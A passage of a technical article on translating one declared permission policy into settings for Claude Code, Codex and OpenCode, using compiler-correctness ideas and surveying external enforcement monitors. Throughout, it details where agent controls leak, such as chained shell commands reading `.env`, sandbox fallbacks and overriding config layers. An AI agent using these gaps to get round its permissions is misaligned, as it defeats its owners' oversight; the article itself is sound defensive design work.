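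Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests, which seldom fail on the main version of LLVM. They detected 121 refinement violations, of which 15 came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which were fixed by publication.

Alive2 can also miss bugs because it follows loops only for a fixed number of iterations. It found 29 of 36 publicly known bugs picked at random. Its coverage was much lower on a complete application. When LLVM compiled the SQLite database, optimizations changed about 12,200 functions. Alive2 validated 2,314 of these changes, found 38 violations, and ran out of time or memory on about 2,200. Most of the others used features it didn't support. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues extend the approach to the compiler stage that produces code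 for AArch64 processors.

The most important finding for permission policies is about LLVM's specification, which is written in informal English. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings for one interaction between two language features, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. As a result, LLVM could compile programs wrongly even when each part was correct under its own reading. A validator alone couldn't settle which meaning to use, so the researchers had to explain the options to LLVM's developers, get them to agree on one, and help change both the specification and the code.

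### A correct translation can still remove a protection

A function reads a cryptographic key, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that it doesn't stay in memory. No later instruction reads the zeros, so an optimizing compiler deletes the overwriting step. The key then remains in memory, where a weakness elsewhere in the application could expose it, even though researchers have formally proved this optimization correct and the program's inputs and outputs stay the same.

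D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, use this example and sort such losses into three kinds: secrets that persist in memory, security checks that disappear because of undefined behavior, and side channels, such as a running time that depends on a secret. They trace the gap to proofs that model the state of the program but not that of the underlying machine. In their view, existing proof methods could detect these losses if researchers used a more detailed model of the machine.

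Checking a translation can become much harder when it must preserve more detail. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that an algorithm can efficiently check whether deleting unused assignments preserves a program's function, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the same deletion has introduced a new leak. For several other optimizations, they found that correctness does guarantee security. People also disagree about who is at fault when a correct optimization makes code insecure. According to *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compiler developers expect users to know the language's rules in full, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

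A translation can change any part of a permission policy's behavior that the definition of correctness doesn't cover. If the team checks only the decisions on the agent's file-reading tool, a native policy that denies that tool access to `.env` would pass even if the agent could print the same file from the shell. The definition has to be based on what a call does, regardless of which tool is used.

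### Source and target actions that don't match

The declared policy is written in terms of reading, editing, testing and pushing, but the runtime has tools that take inputs. A single shell command can do several of these actions at once. CompCert's theorem compares records of the same kind of event in the source and compiled programs, so it doesn't directly apply here.

*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) generalizes the definition of compiler correctness. A trace is the record of one run, usually a sequence of events. The source and target traces can contain different events, and a relation specifies which source traces correspond to which target traces. A compiler is correct with respect to that relation if every trace of the compiled program is related to some trace of the source program.

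In one of the paper's examples, the source language can send a nested group of numbers in a single action, but the target language can send only one number at a time, so the compiler turns one action into several. If the source program never sends the number 13, neither does the compiled program. But a ban on sending 4, 6, 5 and 7 with one particular nesting is lost, because every nesting of those numbers produces the same four target actions. For that ban, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program. A policy can lose a rule in the same way. If the declared policy distinguishes two cases that look identical to the runtime, the translator has to apply the stricter rule to both or lose the restriction.

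The target may also have events with no counterpart in the source, such as writing to the hard drive. Abate and colleagues examine a relation under which compiled code can do anything once the source program reaches an undefined operation. Under this relation, proving that the compiled program never writes to the drive requires proving that the source program never reaches such an operation.

All of this depends on choosing a sensible relation. If the relation links every source trace to every target trace, every compiler counts as correct. Abate and colleagues give a less obviously bad relation that has the same problem. They recommend working out which properties a relation preserves before trusting a theorem that uses it.

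### A definition for permissions

The definition in this section adapts these compiler definitions to permissions, but it isn't a result from the compiler literature. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the closest published condition for agents. It requires that every effect the installed controls allow, once mapped into the policy's terms, be one that the approved policy permits.

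In one example, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The structured policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver anything to anyone, so the user's restriction is lost even though each component did its own job properly.

Their condition divides effects into permitted and forbidden ones, so it needs an addition to cover "ask". *Agentao* (2026), which presents a runtime for tool-using agents, has a suitable form for the runtime's side. It uses a function that maps the tool, its inputs, the runtime's state and the active policy to allow, prompt or deny. The state matters because the same relative file path can refer to different files in different working directories. Below, "runtime action" means a tool call with its inputs in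 a particular state.

```
Order the decisions:  deny < ask < allow

P(a)   the declared policy's decision on the declared action a
m(r)   the set of declared actions that the runtime action r can perform
D(r)   the runtime's decision on r under the native policy

The translation is faithful if, for every runtime action r:

  D(r) ≤ the strictest P(a) for any a in m(r),   when m(r) is not empty
  D(r) = deny,                                   when m(r) is empty
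```

An exact translation also makes no decision stricter than it has to be, so the sign ≤ becomes an equals sign.

The line for an empty set is necessary. By the usual mathematical convention, the strictest member of an empty set of decisions is "allow", since nothing in the set imposes a limit. Without the line, a tool that nobody has mapped to any declared action would be allowed to do anything. The drawback is that a harmless new tool stays blocked until somebody maps it.

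The definition amounts to applying Zhou and Zhang's condition twice, once to the calls that run without a person's approval and once to the calls that run if a person approves. This is the same method as sending Cedar each request twice, first with `approved` set to false and then with it set to true.

A faithful translation preserves the declared policy's prohibitions. Suppose the team has used Cedar's analysis to establish that the declared policy denies every read of the secrets file. For any runtime action r that can perform such a read, the set m(r) contains an action with the decision "deny". Since "deny" is the strictest decision, a faithful translation must also deny r. The team therefore has to prove the prohibition only once for it to hold in every runtime for which it has a faithful translation. Permissions are not preserved in this way, so a proof that the declared policy permits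 an action does not guarantee that a runtime will permit it.

### One command that runs the tests and reads the secrets

The shell command `npm test && cat .env` runs the project's tests and, if they pass, prints the secrets file. The declared policy allows one of these actions and denies the other.

| Runtime action | Declared actions it performs | Declared decisions | Loosest faithful decision |
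|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Run the tests | Allow | Allow |
| `npm test && git push` | Run the tests, push code | Allow, ask | Ask |
| `npm test && cat .env` | Run the tests, read the secrets file | Allow, deny | Deny |
| A call to an unmapped tool | None | None | Deny |

"Ask" would not be faithful for the third command. Under the team's rule, the agent may never read the file, and a person who answers a prompt about a test run shouldn't be able to waive that rule by accident. If a runtime splits the command, the definition applies to each part separately, so the runtime can run the tests and refuse the rest.

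The result depends on the mapping m. If m lists only the test run for the third command, the definition accepts "allow" and counts the translation as faithful, even though the command might do more. This is the problem of the badly chosen relation again. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the mapping to cover everything a call might do, since listing an unnecessary action can only make the required decision stricter.

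Taken seriously, that requirement causes trouble in the table's first row. Since a test suite can open files itself, `npm test` on its own might read the secrets file, and a cautious mapping has to include that, which means denying the tests altogether. A sandbox resolves this. If the operating system closes `.env` to every process that the shell starts, the test run can no longer read the file, and "allow" is faithful again. (By the same reasoning, the runtime could then let the combined command start, because the read inside it would fail. Denying the whole command would still be faithful, but stricter than necessary.)

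The native policy therefore consists of the rules and the sandbox settings together. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The translation is then no longer faithful, even though the rule that allows the tests has not changed.

### Faithful and useless

A native policy with a single rule that denies everything is faithful to every declared policy, so that rule is always a valid output for a permission translator. Zhou and Zhang note that an implementation that blocks permitted operations preserves the policy's restrictions but prevents useful work. Compilers have a milder form of this problem. A compiled program always has some behavior, and refinement requires it to be one of the source program's behaviors, so a verified compiler can avoid translating a program only by reporting an error.

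Usefulness therefore needs its own condition. Requiring the translation to match the declared policy exactly would be enough, but an exact match is often impossible. OpenCode rejects every "ask" when it runs unattended, so no translation can preserve the declared "ask" for the team's push in an overnight job. A runtime's patterns may also be too coarse to separate two files that the declared policy treats differently.

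A more practical condition uses a list of the calls the agent needs, each with its declared decision. For the team, the list might include editing a file in `src` and running the tests without a prompt, and pushing after a prompt. A translation is useful if the runtime gives every listed call its declared decision, which the team can check by making the calls. Faithfulness is harder to establish because it covers every possible call, including those nobody thought to list. Leroy makes the same division for CompCert, using a proof to show that it never silently produces wrong code and tests to find out whether it compiles the programs of interest.

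Turning "allow" into "ask" is also faithful, and a cautious translator might do it often, but this is probably less safe than it looks. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all of their prompts, and a person who has to approve twenty harmless test runs may well give less thought to the one push that needs it. Where a rule has no counterpart that is both faithful and useful, the translator can report an error, as CompCert does, and leave the choice to the owner.

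### How far the comparison with compilers holds

CompCert's description of PowerPC left out a constraint, even though processors have published specifications and a chip's instructions do not normally change after it is sold. An agent runtime, by contrast, usually has documentation written for users and a new release every few weeks. In the definition above, D stands for the decisions of one version of the runtime, so a proof about that version does not apply to the next until somebody checks that the relevant parts are the same.

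The mapping can also change. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The runtime still makes the same decision about the call, but the call now also performs an action that the declared policy may forbid.

LLVM is probably a better comparison than PowerPC. It also has an informal specification, hundreds of contributors and frequent changes. Lopes and colleagues found that its developers had not agreed on what some of the language meant. An agent runtime's documentation may leave similar questions open, such as whether a pattern covers subdirectories. Whoever writes a translator then has to guess, or read the current version's source code if it is public.

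Translation validation checks each new output, so it suits a translator that changes often. But a runtime update can break the guarantee while leaving the declared policy, the translator and the native settings unchanged, so nothing triggers the validator. The team has to rerun the validation for every runtime release against an updated description of the runtime, which somebody has to write. Without that description, the team can only test each release.

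One advantage of checking permissions rather than programs is that policy languages can be much simpler. Cedar's language is simple enough that its analysis answers typical queries almost at once, whereas Alive2 reached no verdict on most of the changed SQLite functions. Zhou and Zhang say that a mechanical check of their condition would require the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects to be in a suitably restricted logic, the mapping to cover every resource a call can reach, and confinement to block every route around the checks.

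A language like Cedar can meet the requirement on the policy. The mapping is manageable for an editing tool that takes one path and changes one file. It is not manageable for the shell, because a command can start any program, and no general method can determine in advance everything an arbitrary program will do. The translator has to assume the worst about such a command or rely on a sandbox to limit what the command can reach.

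## Translating one policy for several agent runtimes

Suppose some of the team's developers use Claude Code, some use Codex and some use OpenCode. The same declared policy applies to all of them. Its five Cedar rules cover reading files, editing `src`, running the tests, pushing code, and the secrets file, `.env`. The policy denies everything else. The team must rewrite it in each runtime's settings format, and the formats differ in much more than syntax.

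### The same policy in three formats

For Claude Code, the policy fits in one settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(/.env)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false
  }
}
```

Reading needs no rule, because Claude Code reads files in the working directory without asking. The sandbox is needed because the deny rule alone doesn't stop a test suite from opening `.env`. The last setting counters a side effect of the sandbox. According to Anthropic, once the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed shell commands without a prompt, including commands that no rule mentions. A team that turned on the sandbox to protect one file would therefore change most other commands from "ask" to "allow", though the rule for pushing would still cause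 a prompt. The team also has to select Manual mode, since recent versions start in auto mode.

Codex needs two files. The first contains a permission profile, which limits what sandboxed commands can read, write and reach over the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles as a beta feature that may change.

```toml
default_permissions = "team"
web_search = "disabled"

[approval_policy.granular]
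rules = true
sandbox_approval = false
mcp_elicitations = false
request_permissions = false
skill_approval = false

[permissions.team.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.team.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
".env" = "deny"
```

The entry `":minimal"` lets commands read the system files that common developer tools need. The approvals block uses an option from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* that keeps prompts from command rules and automatically rejects other approval requests, such as a request to leave the sandbox.

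The second file contains the command rules, and the team needs only one:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

Adding a rule for the tests to this file would be a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, `allow` here lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Translating Claude Code's `npm test` rule literally would therefore let the test suite read `.env`. Without a rule, the tests run inside the sandbox, also without a prompt.

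OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a list of rules, each with an action, a resource and an effect:

```json
"permissions": [
  { "action": "*",     "resource": "*",          "effect": "deny" },
  { "action": "read",  "resource": "*",          "effect": "allow" },
  { "action": "read",  "resource": ".env",       "effect": "deny" },
  { "action": "edit",  "resource": "src/*",      "effect": "allow" },
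  { "action": "shell", "resource": "npm test *", "effect": "allow" },
  { "action": "shell", "resource": "git push *", "effect": "ask" }
]
```

The first rule reproduces Cedar's default, and the others are exceptions to it. Barbaste and colleagues found no operating system sandbox in OpenCode, so the translation consists only of these rules.

### Matching commands by text or by word

Claude Code's `Bash(npm test *)` is a text pattern in which `*` stands for any characters. Codex instead compares the first words of a command with a list, where each item is either a fixed word or a set of alternatives. A Claude Code rule without a `*` can require a command to end after `npm test`, but a Codex rule can't, because it matches no matter what words follow.

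A Codex rule can't skip a word in the middle of a command. OpenAI's example rule for `gh pr view`, a command that displays a proposed code change, doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Claude Code allows a `*` in the middle of a pattern, so `Bash(git * main)` covers every git command that ends in "main", but Codex has no equivalent. If the Claude Code rule is an allow rule, a translator can leave it out and accept more permission prompts. If it is a deny rule, the translator has to forbid all git commands or lose part of the restriction.

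An agent can also put several commands on one line. All three runtimes split simple chains and check each part. But when a script contains variables, redirection or loops, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, so the team's rule for pushing doesn't match it. This is conservative for `allow` rules, as OpenAI describes it, because Codex won't approve a command it hasn't examined, but it also means that restrictions stop applying. The team then depends on the sandbox, where a push fails because the team's profile gives commands no network access. Claude Code applies deny and ask rules even to commands inside loops, and in Manual mode it asks about commands it can't fully parse.

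### Where a path starts and how far it reaches

Cedar's pattern `src/*` covers everything below the top-level `src` directory, because Cedar's `*` also matches slashes. OpenCode's `*` does the same, so the pattern carries over unchanged. In Claude Code, a single `*` stays within one level of directories, so the translator has to write `/src/**`.

A leading slash also affects which files a rule covers. Without one, an allow rule for `Edit(src/**)` covers only the top-level `src`, while a deny or ask rule with the same text covers any directory named `src`, at any depth. `Read(.env)` matches a file of that name anywhere in the project, but the team's Cedar rule covers only the one at the top. `Read(/.env)` is therefore the exact translation, and `Read(.env)` is a tightened one, which many teams would probably prefer.

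The directory where a session starts can matter more than a rule's pattern. Claude Code loads shared project settings only from that directory, not from parent directories, so a developer who starts it inside `src` works without any of the team's shared rules.

In Codex, the profile's paths apply to every workspace root, which is any directory that the session or the profile treats as a project. If a developer adds a second project to the same profile, its `src` directory also becomes writable, even though the team never declared it writable.

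### Which rules load and which one wins

Claude Code and OpenCode resolve conflicts between rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, while OpenCode applies the last matching rule. Codex uses two other methods, one for commands and one for files. For commands, it applies the strictest decision among all matching rules, which gives the same result as Claude Code's order. For files, the entry with the more specific path wins, and "deny" takes precedence only between entries for the same path.

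This matters when the policy contains an exception. Suppose the team forbids reading the `config` directory but wants to keep `config/public` readable. In Codex, two entries express this exactly. OpenCode can express it too, provided the exception comes after the prohibition. In Claude Code, an allow rule can't override a deny rule. The deny list has its own notation for exceptions, but an exception can't reopen part of a directory that another rule blocks as a whole. If the team blocks `config` with a single rule, `config/public` becomes unreadable too, and the translated policy is stricter than the original.

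In some runtimes, more specific or later rules can also weaken a prohibition. In Claude Code, a deny rule from any settings file overrides an allow rule from any other. But a higher layer of Codex's configuration can replace an entry in a profile, so it could change `.env` from "deny" to "read". OpenCode adds an individual agent's rules after the general ones, so they can also override a denial. To prevent this, Codex administrators can impose requirements that users can't relax, and OpenCode has a separate list of policies that can only turn an "allow" or "ask" into a "deny".

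Codex normally ignores the profile and applies its older sandbox settings if any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode` or the developer passes the `--sandbox` option. The team's prohibition on `.env` then no longer applies, even though neither setting mentions `.env`. An organization can avoid this by centrally listing the profiles it permits, which makes Codex use profiles even when the older settings are present.

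Some rules don't load until the developer marks the project as trusted. Claude Code holds back only the allow rules in the shared project file and applies the deny and ask rules from the start, so an untrusted project runs under stricter rules than a trusted one. Codex holds back all of a project's command rules, including the restrictive ones. It may also start in read-only mode until the developer trusts the directory, which would make up for most of the missing restrictions.

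### Tool names and what they cover

In Claude Code and OpenCode, permission rules refer to tools by name, and one name can cover several tools. OpenCode's `edit` covers its edit, write and patch tools, and Claude Code's `Edit` covers all its built-in editing tools. Codex's profile limits which files a sandboxed command can open, whichever program opens them, and doesn't name any tools.

A rule on a tool can only use the inputs that the runtime checks. OpenCode matches rules for its text-search tool, `grep`, against the search expression, not the directory. OpenCode therefore has no rule for "search everything except the secrets file", and the team can only permit all searches, including ones that return lines from `.env`, or forbid them all. The first rule in the list above forbids searching, which is faithful to the policy but will slow the agent down.

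Tool names can differ even between products from one company. In Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, Claude runs shell commands through a tool that isn't called `Bash`. Claude Code still applies a deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool to this tool, but it never applies a `Bash` allow rule to it. The mismatch can therefore cause extra permission prompts but not unintended approvals.

Tools from outside servers leave a larger gap. OpenAI lists connectors, MCP servers and browser control among the parts of Codex that have their own controls. A connected file server could return the contents of `.env` even when the profile denies that file to every sandboxed command.

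The team also has reason to test the profile itself. Duke University's guide for its Codex users, *Introduction and Control Model*, warns that as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of the configuration, although OpenAI's documentation described read limits as configurable. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but the team can't mark the rule as exact for its own installation from the documentation alone.

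### Calls that no rule mentions

The team's policy allows pushing but doesn't mention committing, which records changes locally before a push. Cedar denies the commit by default. Claude Code in Manual mode asks a person for approval. In Codex, the commit fails because it has to write to the project's `.git` directory, which the profile leaves read-only, and Codex rejects the request to run the command outside the sandbox. OpenCode's defaults would let the agent commit without asking, and only the team's first rule prevents this. The team probably wants to allow commits, in which case the declared policy needs another rule.

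The definition of a faithful translation doesn't require Codex to block every unlisted command. An unlisted build script inside the sandbox can read project files other than `.env` and change files in `src`, and the declared policy allows both. By default, Codex can also search an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, even when commands have no network access. The declared policy doesn't permit that, so the configuration above turns web search off.

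In Claude Code, manual mode asks about unlisted shell commands and edits, which is looser than the declared "deny". Don't-ask mode denies them, but it also denies every push because it never prompts. A broad deny rule doesn't help, since an ask rule can't make an exception to it. To deny unlisted calls and still prompt for pushes, the team can use a hook, which can deny a call or force a prompt. The hook's script could deny everything outside the team's list and leave pushes to the ask rule. The team would then have to maintain that script as part of the native policy.

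A translator should write an explicit rule where it can, rather than rely on a runtime's default. In the source code that Barbaste and colleagues read in July 2026, OpenCode's newer permission engine denied calls that no rule covered. OpenCode's version 2 documentation now says every agent has a base policy that starts by allowing everything, including access to files outside the project. If a translator had left out an initial deny-all rule in July because the engine already denied by default, the resulting policy would now be much more permissive.

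The team's list also overrides one of OpenCode's own protections. The base policy requires approval to read files such as `.env.local`, but the team's later read rule allows it. This matches the declared policy, which mentions only `.env`, but may not be what the team intended.

### What happens to "ask"

When somebody is present, all three runtimes can prompt before a push, but in OpenCode one click can permanently stop those prompts for a project. Its "Allow always" option saves an allow rule that changes later "ask" decisions to "allow", though it never overrides a configured "deny". Claude Code also saves allow rules, but an ask rule takes priority over them. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so it still prompts if a `prompt` rule and a saved `allow` rule both match.

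A runtime may also send an approval request to a model instead of a person. Codex's Auto-review may let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed. If Auto-review approves a push, no person has approved it, and the translation is looser than the policy. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action that matches an explicit ask rule still goes to a person.

During an overnight job, nobody is available to answer permission prompts. Claude Code's don't-ask mode denies the push. Codex can run with prompts switched off, and the push can't succeed because the profile provides no network access. For OpenCode, the result depends on the program that runs it. The unattended runs described earlier reject every permission request, but according to OpenCode's documentation, non-interactive programs control how requests are answered, so another program could approve the push.

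The table below marks each declared rule for the three translations above. Unless otherwise noted, a person is present and Claude Code is in Manual mode.

| Declared rule | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Exact | Exact | Exact for the reading tool; tightened for text search |
| Edit files in `src` | Exact | Exact for a single project; loosened if a developer adds another | Exact |
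| Run the tests | Exact, if the sandbox's limits match the policy | Exact, if the tests write only to `src` and need no network; otherwise tightened | Loosened, because nothing limits what the tests do |
| Ask before pushing | Exact | Exact for simple commands; otherwise tightened | Exact until someone chooses "Allow always"; then loosened |
| Ask before pushing, with nobody present | Tightened to "deny" | Tightened to "deny" | Depends on the program running it |
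| Never read `.env` | Exact with the sandbox; loosened without it | Exact for sandboxed commands, according to the documentation | Exact for the reading tool; impossible to express for the test process |
| Deny everything else | Loosened to "ask" | Exact for local commands; other tools need their own settings | Exact |

In OpenCode, the rules for the tests conflict with the rules for the secrets file. To translate the policy faithfully, the team would have to forbid the tests or run OpenCode in a container without that file.

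### One definition compiled for seven runtimes

Some projects generate these files instead of writing them by hand for every agent and runtime. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents a compiler that turns one definition of an agent into settings for Cursor, Claude Code, VS Code, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro. Madatha proposed it partly because organizations that use several tools must otherwise rewrite and maintain the same instructions for each.

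An agent definition is a text file with a machine-readable header that lists the agent's tools and paths and assigns it to one of five tiers, from `readonly` to `orchestrator`. Each tier has a list of permitted tools, so the compiler stops with an error if the definition for a read-only reviewer includes a shell.

The team's policy doesn't fit any of the tiers. Only the `scribe` tier restricts writing to declared paths, but agents in that tier have no shell and can't run tests. No tier has an equivalent of "ask before pushing".

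Madatha argues that compilation preserves certain properties of a definition. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

The property holds when every tool in the definition is permitted for its tier, every path in the definition passes a check for attempts to escape the permitted directories, and the stamp on the record of the installed definition is valid.

We assume that the compiler's output depends only on the definition, and that the compiler adds or removes no tools or paths (A1). We also assume that the checks for (a) and (b) run before compilation and that a failure stops it (A2). Finally, we assume that each runtime, reading its compiled file, finds the same tools and write paths that the definition lists (A3).

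The conclusion:
  If A1 to A3 hold and the definition has the property, then the
  compiled settings have it for every supported runtime.
```

By A2, the definition has passed checks (a) and (b) before the compiler writes any file. By A1, the compiled file contains the same tools and paths, and by A3, the runtime reads them back unchanged. Part (c) holds because the stamp refers to the original definition and not to the compiled file.

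The argument depends mostly on A1 and A3, which together already amount to saying that each runtime ends up with the right lists. It adds that the owner can check tiers and paths once, in the definition, instead of seven times. That is useful, but it concerns only the contents of the settings and doesn't show that a runtime denies anything. Madatha acknowledges this explicitly and says the argument does not rely on a fourth assumption, A4, that all runtimes enforce the settings equally.

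Madatha had not yet tested A3 for each runtime, but describes testing one runtime as a day's work and plans to do such tests later. Madatha did check that all 237 definitions in the collection compiled for all seven runtimes without violating any runtime's format. However, a file with a valid format can still fail A3. For example, a compiler that produced Claude Code's ineffective `Write(docs/**)` rule would pass a format check.

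Madatha also injected 45 faults: 10 altered files, 15 definitions with tools outside their tier, and 20 forbidden commands or paths. The system caught all of them, but Madatha stresses that these tests show only that the detectors can detect inputs designed to trigger them.

Part (c) also has a practical limit. The stamp refers to the definition, so it stays valid even if a developer edits the compiled Claude Code file by hand.

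### Codex's permission layers

In Madatha's comparison of runtimes, the entry for runtime enforcement in Codex is "None". One month later, Barbaste and colleagues described four layers of permissions in Codex's source code:

- **Command rules** allow, prompt for or forbid commands, as in the team's rule for pushing. Similar rules cover network addresses.
- **Hooks** can block or allow a call, as in Claude Code.
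- **Auto-review**, named Guardian in the code, refuses an action if the reviewing model runs out of time or returns a malformed answer.
- **The sandbox** works on Linux, macOS and Windows.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Madatha's table lists `AGENTS.md` as Codex's configuration file. Codex gives the instructions in this file to the model but doesn't enforce them. If a compiler writes "this agent may only read files" there, the model may comply, but Codex won't block an edit because of that sentence, so "None" is accurate in this sense. Barbaste and colleagues looked at the rest of the runtime, where command rules and sandbox settings are in other files.

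That doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. Madatha also writes that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro have no runtime enforcement at the level of tools. Codex's hooks can block individual tool calls. OpenCode's documentation includes permission rules inside the definition of a single agent, which is the very level Madatha discusses. For these two runtimes, Madatha's claim seems too broad, or at least out of date. (Madatha does label the comparison approximate and notes that the formats change quickly.)

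Even people who read the source code can get a format wrong. The April edition of Barbaste and colleagues' study described only two permission mechanisms in Codex and showed the command rules in the wrong language. The July edition corrects this and states that the rules were already in Starlark, a restricted relative of Python. A translator written from the April description would have produced files that Codex couldn't use as command rules.

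A compiler can therefore do much more for Codex than write `AGENTS.md`. It could generate a permission profile and command rules, like those for the team above. Madatha's system already installs hooks that screen commands in Claude Code and Cursor. Codex's hook events have almost the same names as Claude Code's, so adding Codex should be feasible. But installing the hook wouldn't be enough, because according to OpenAI, Codex doesn't run a hook from outside the organization's managed settings until somebody has reviewed and trusted it.

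### Importing Claude Code settings into Codex

Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex also includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. They treat this as part of a wider pattern of runtimes copying one another's interfaces.

Importing a settings file doesn't by itself preserve its permissions. An importer handling the team's four Claude Code rules would have to leave the allow rule for `npm test` out of Codex's command rules, because `allow` there removes the sandbox. The deny rule for `.env` and the edit rule for `src` would have to go in a profile, since command rules don't cover files. Only the push rule has a close counterpart among the command rules. A developer who uses the importer should therefore compare the resulting files with the declared policy rather than with the old Claude Code settings, which were themselves translated from that policy.

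### A compiler that checks its outputs against each other

*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler with a wider range of targets. The compiler's source language comes from the Semantic Router, which selects the AI model that answers a request. Policies in this language use signals, such as a detector's score for personal data in a message, and a tree of conditions that leads to a decision.

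From one source file, the compiler can produce four groups of outputs:

- Configuration for the gateway that chooses models, the only target already in production
- Decision code for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and settings for OpenClaw, which connects agents to chat services
- Checks on tool calls and on messages between agents
- Network rules and other settings for the servers and network equipment underneath

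The compiler doesn't target Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, so the team couldn't use it for its own policy. It is still interesting for how it tries to keep its outputs consistent.

The compiler runs five checks before writing any output. Three cover the policy's logic: every input must reach a decision, no two branches may match the same input, and every branch must be reachable. The compiler can't fully verify the last two when a condition depends on a machine-learning classifier, because it can't predict which messages the classifier will flag. Chen and colleagues rely on tests for those conditions.

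The fourth check follows references, including those from one output to another. For example, if an agent's skill needs an outside service, the generated network rules must permit the connection. An operator who maintains the two files separately might add the service to one and forget the other.

In the fifth check, the compiler confirms that all outputs carry the same hash, a short code computed from the source file. Chen and colleagues give the example of three teams that each keep a copy of the same safety threshold. Someone changes the threshold, but the change reaches only two of the copies. If the compiler produced all three, the outdated copy has a different hash, so software can find it automatically.

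The hash shows which source an output came from, but not whether the output means the same as the source. If the compiler translated a condition wrongly for one target, that output would still carry the correct hash. In a milder case from Chen and colleagues' list of targets, the compiler can translate a construct for LangGraph that has no counterpart in OpenClaw. The construct ensures that at most one of several competing signals applies. Both outputs would carry the same hash, even though the OpenClaw output would lack that part of the policy.

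The work is a position paper with prototypes. Chen and colleagues had not connected the tool-call checks to a running server or tried the network equipment settings on a live device.

A translator still has to evaluate the same request under both the declared policy and the native one and compare the decisions, because neither this hash nor Madatha's stamp can replace that comparison. Codex makes this fairly easy for its command rules, because `codex execpolicy check` reports the strictest decision for any command without running it. The check covers only those rules, so it can't show whether the sandbox blocks access to `.env` or whether the developer's session is using the team's profile.

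## Enforcing one policy outside the runtimes

The team could skip most of this translation by keeping the declared policy in one place and checking every runtime's tool calls against it. Before a tool call runs, a shared enforcement point translates the call into a request in the policy's own terms, evaluates the declared rules and returns the decision. The team then doesn't have to reproduce Cedar's precedence in OpenCode's list order, or work out how many asterisks Claude Code needs to cover `src`. Security researchers call this a reference monitor, an idea that dates back to a 1972 US Air Force study. The monitor works only if every relevant call passes through it and the request describes the call correctly.

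### A refund request at Amazon's gateway

AgentCore is Amazon's service for hosting agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and the remote tools it calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the owner stores Cedar or Dogwood policies in a policy engine, outside the agent's code, and attaches the engine to a gateway. The gateway then blocks every tool call that no policy permits.

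Suppose a shop's service agent tries to refund $300 for an order from four months ago. The agent first requests a list of tools from the gateway. The gateway evaluates the policies as far as it can without a call's inputs and leaves out any tool they would always deny, so those tools never reach the model. The refund tool stays on the list because one of AWS's example policies permits refunds under $500. The model calls it with an amount and an order date, and the gateway builds a Cedar request from the login token, the tool's name and these inputs. Cedar denies the call because a second example policy forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The gateway logs the decision and never contacts the refund service.

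In that example, the model supplies the order date as one of the tool's inputs. If it wrongly supplied last week's date, the same rules would allow the refund. Only the refund service, which presumably has the order records, could detect the error.

### One policy function for several coding runtimes

Databricks, a data and AI company, released Omnigent in June 2026 to put a similar checkpoint above other companies' runtimes. In *Introducing Omnigent*, Zaharia and Uhlenhuth describe a runner that wraps each agent in a session with a common interface, and a server that applies the policies. Barbaste and colleagues count eleven vendors' runtimes that Omnigent can coordinate, including five in their study.

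An Omnigent policy is a function. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues explain in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* that the server gives the function the action the agent is attempting and whatever the policy has stored about the session so far. The function returns an updated record and a decision, which can be to allow the action, deny it, ask the user or change the message.

Suppose a developer launches Codex through Omnigent, and the agent installs a new package from npm, the public collection of JavaScript code. The policy allows this and records it. An hour later the agent tries to push. The server intercepts the call, runs the policy function with the stored record, gets "ask" and waits for the developer to answer. If a colleague does the same in Claude Code, the function returns "ask" there too. Neither runtime's rule format could express "ask only after a new package", because neither can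 refer to earlier calls.

Omnigent also includes ready-made policies. One restricts the agent's Google Drive writes to documents it created in the same session. Once the agent opens a confidential document, it may write only to documents on the confidential list and can no longer write to other documents it created.

Because these policies are ordinary program code, the team would lose Cedar's analysis. It could call Cedar from inside the function, but the analysis wouldn't cover the code that updates the record. Omnigent's open-source version is also in alpha. According to Databricks, the hosted version accepts only the built-in contextual policies, so the team would have to run its own server to enforce its own rules.

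### Tracking where information came from

A policy may need to know more than whether an earlier event happened. It may need to know whether that event influenced the current call. FORGE, first released in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, keeps a graph for this purpose. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record every message, tool call and result, and link each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. They write policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. A rule for the team's pushes could be:

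```
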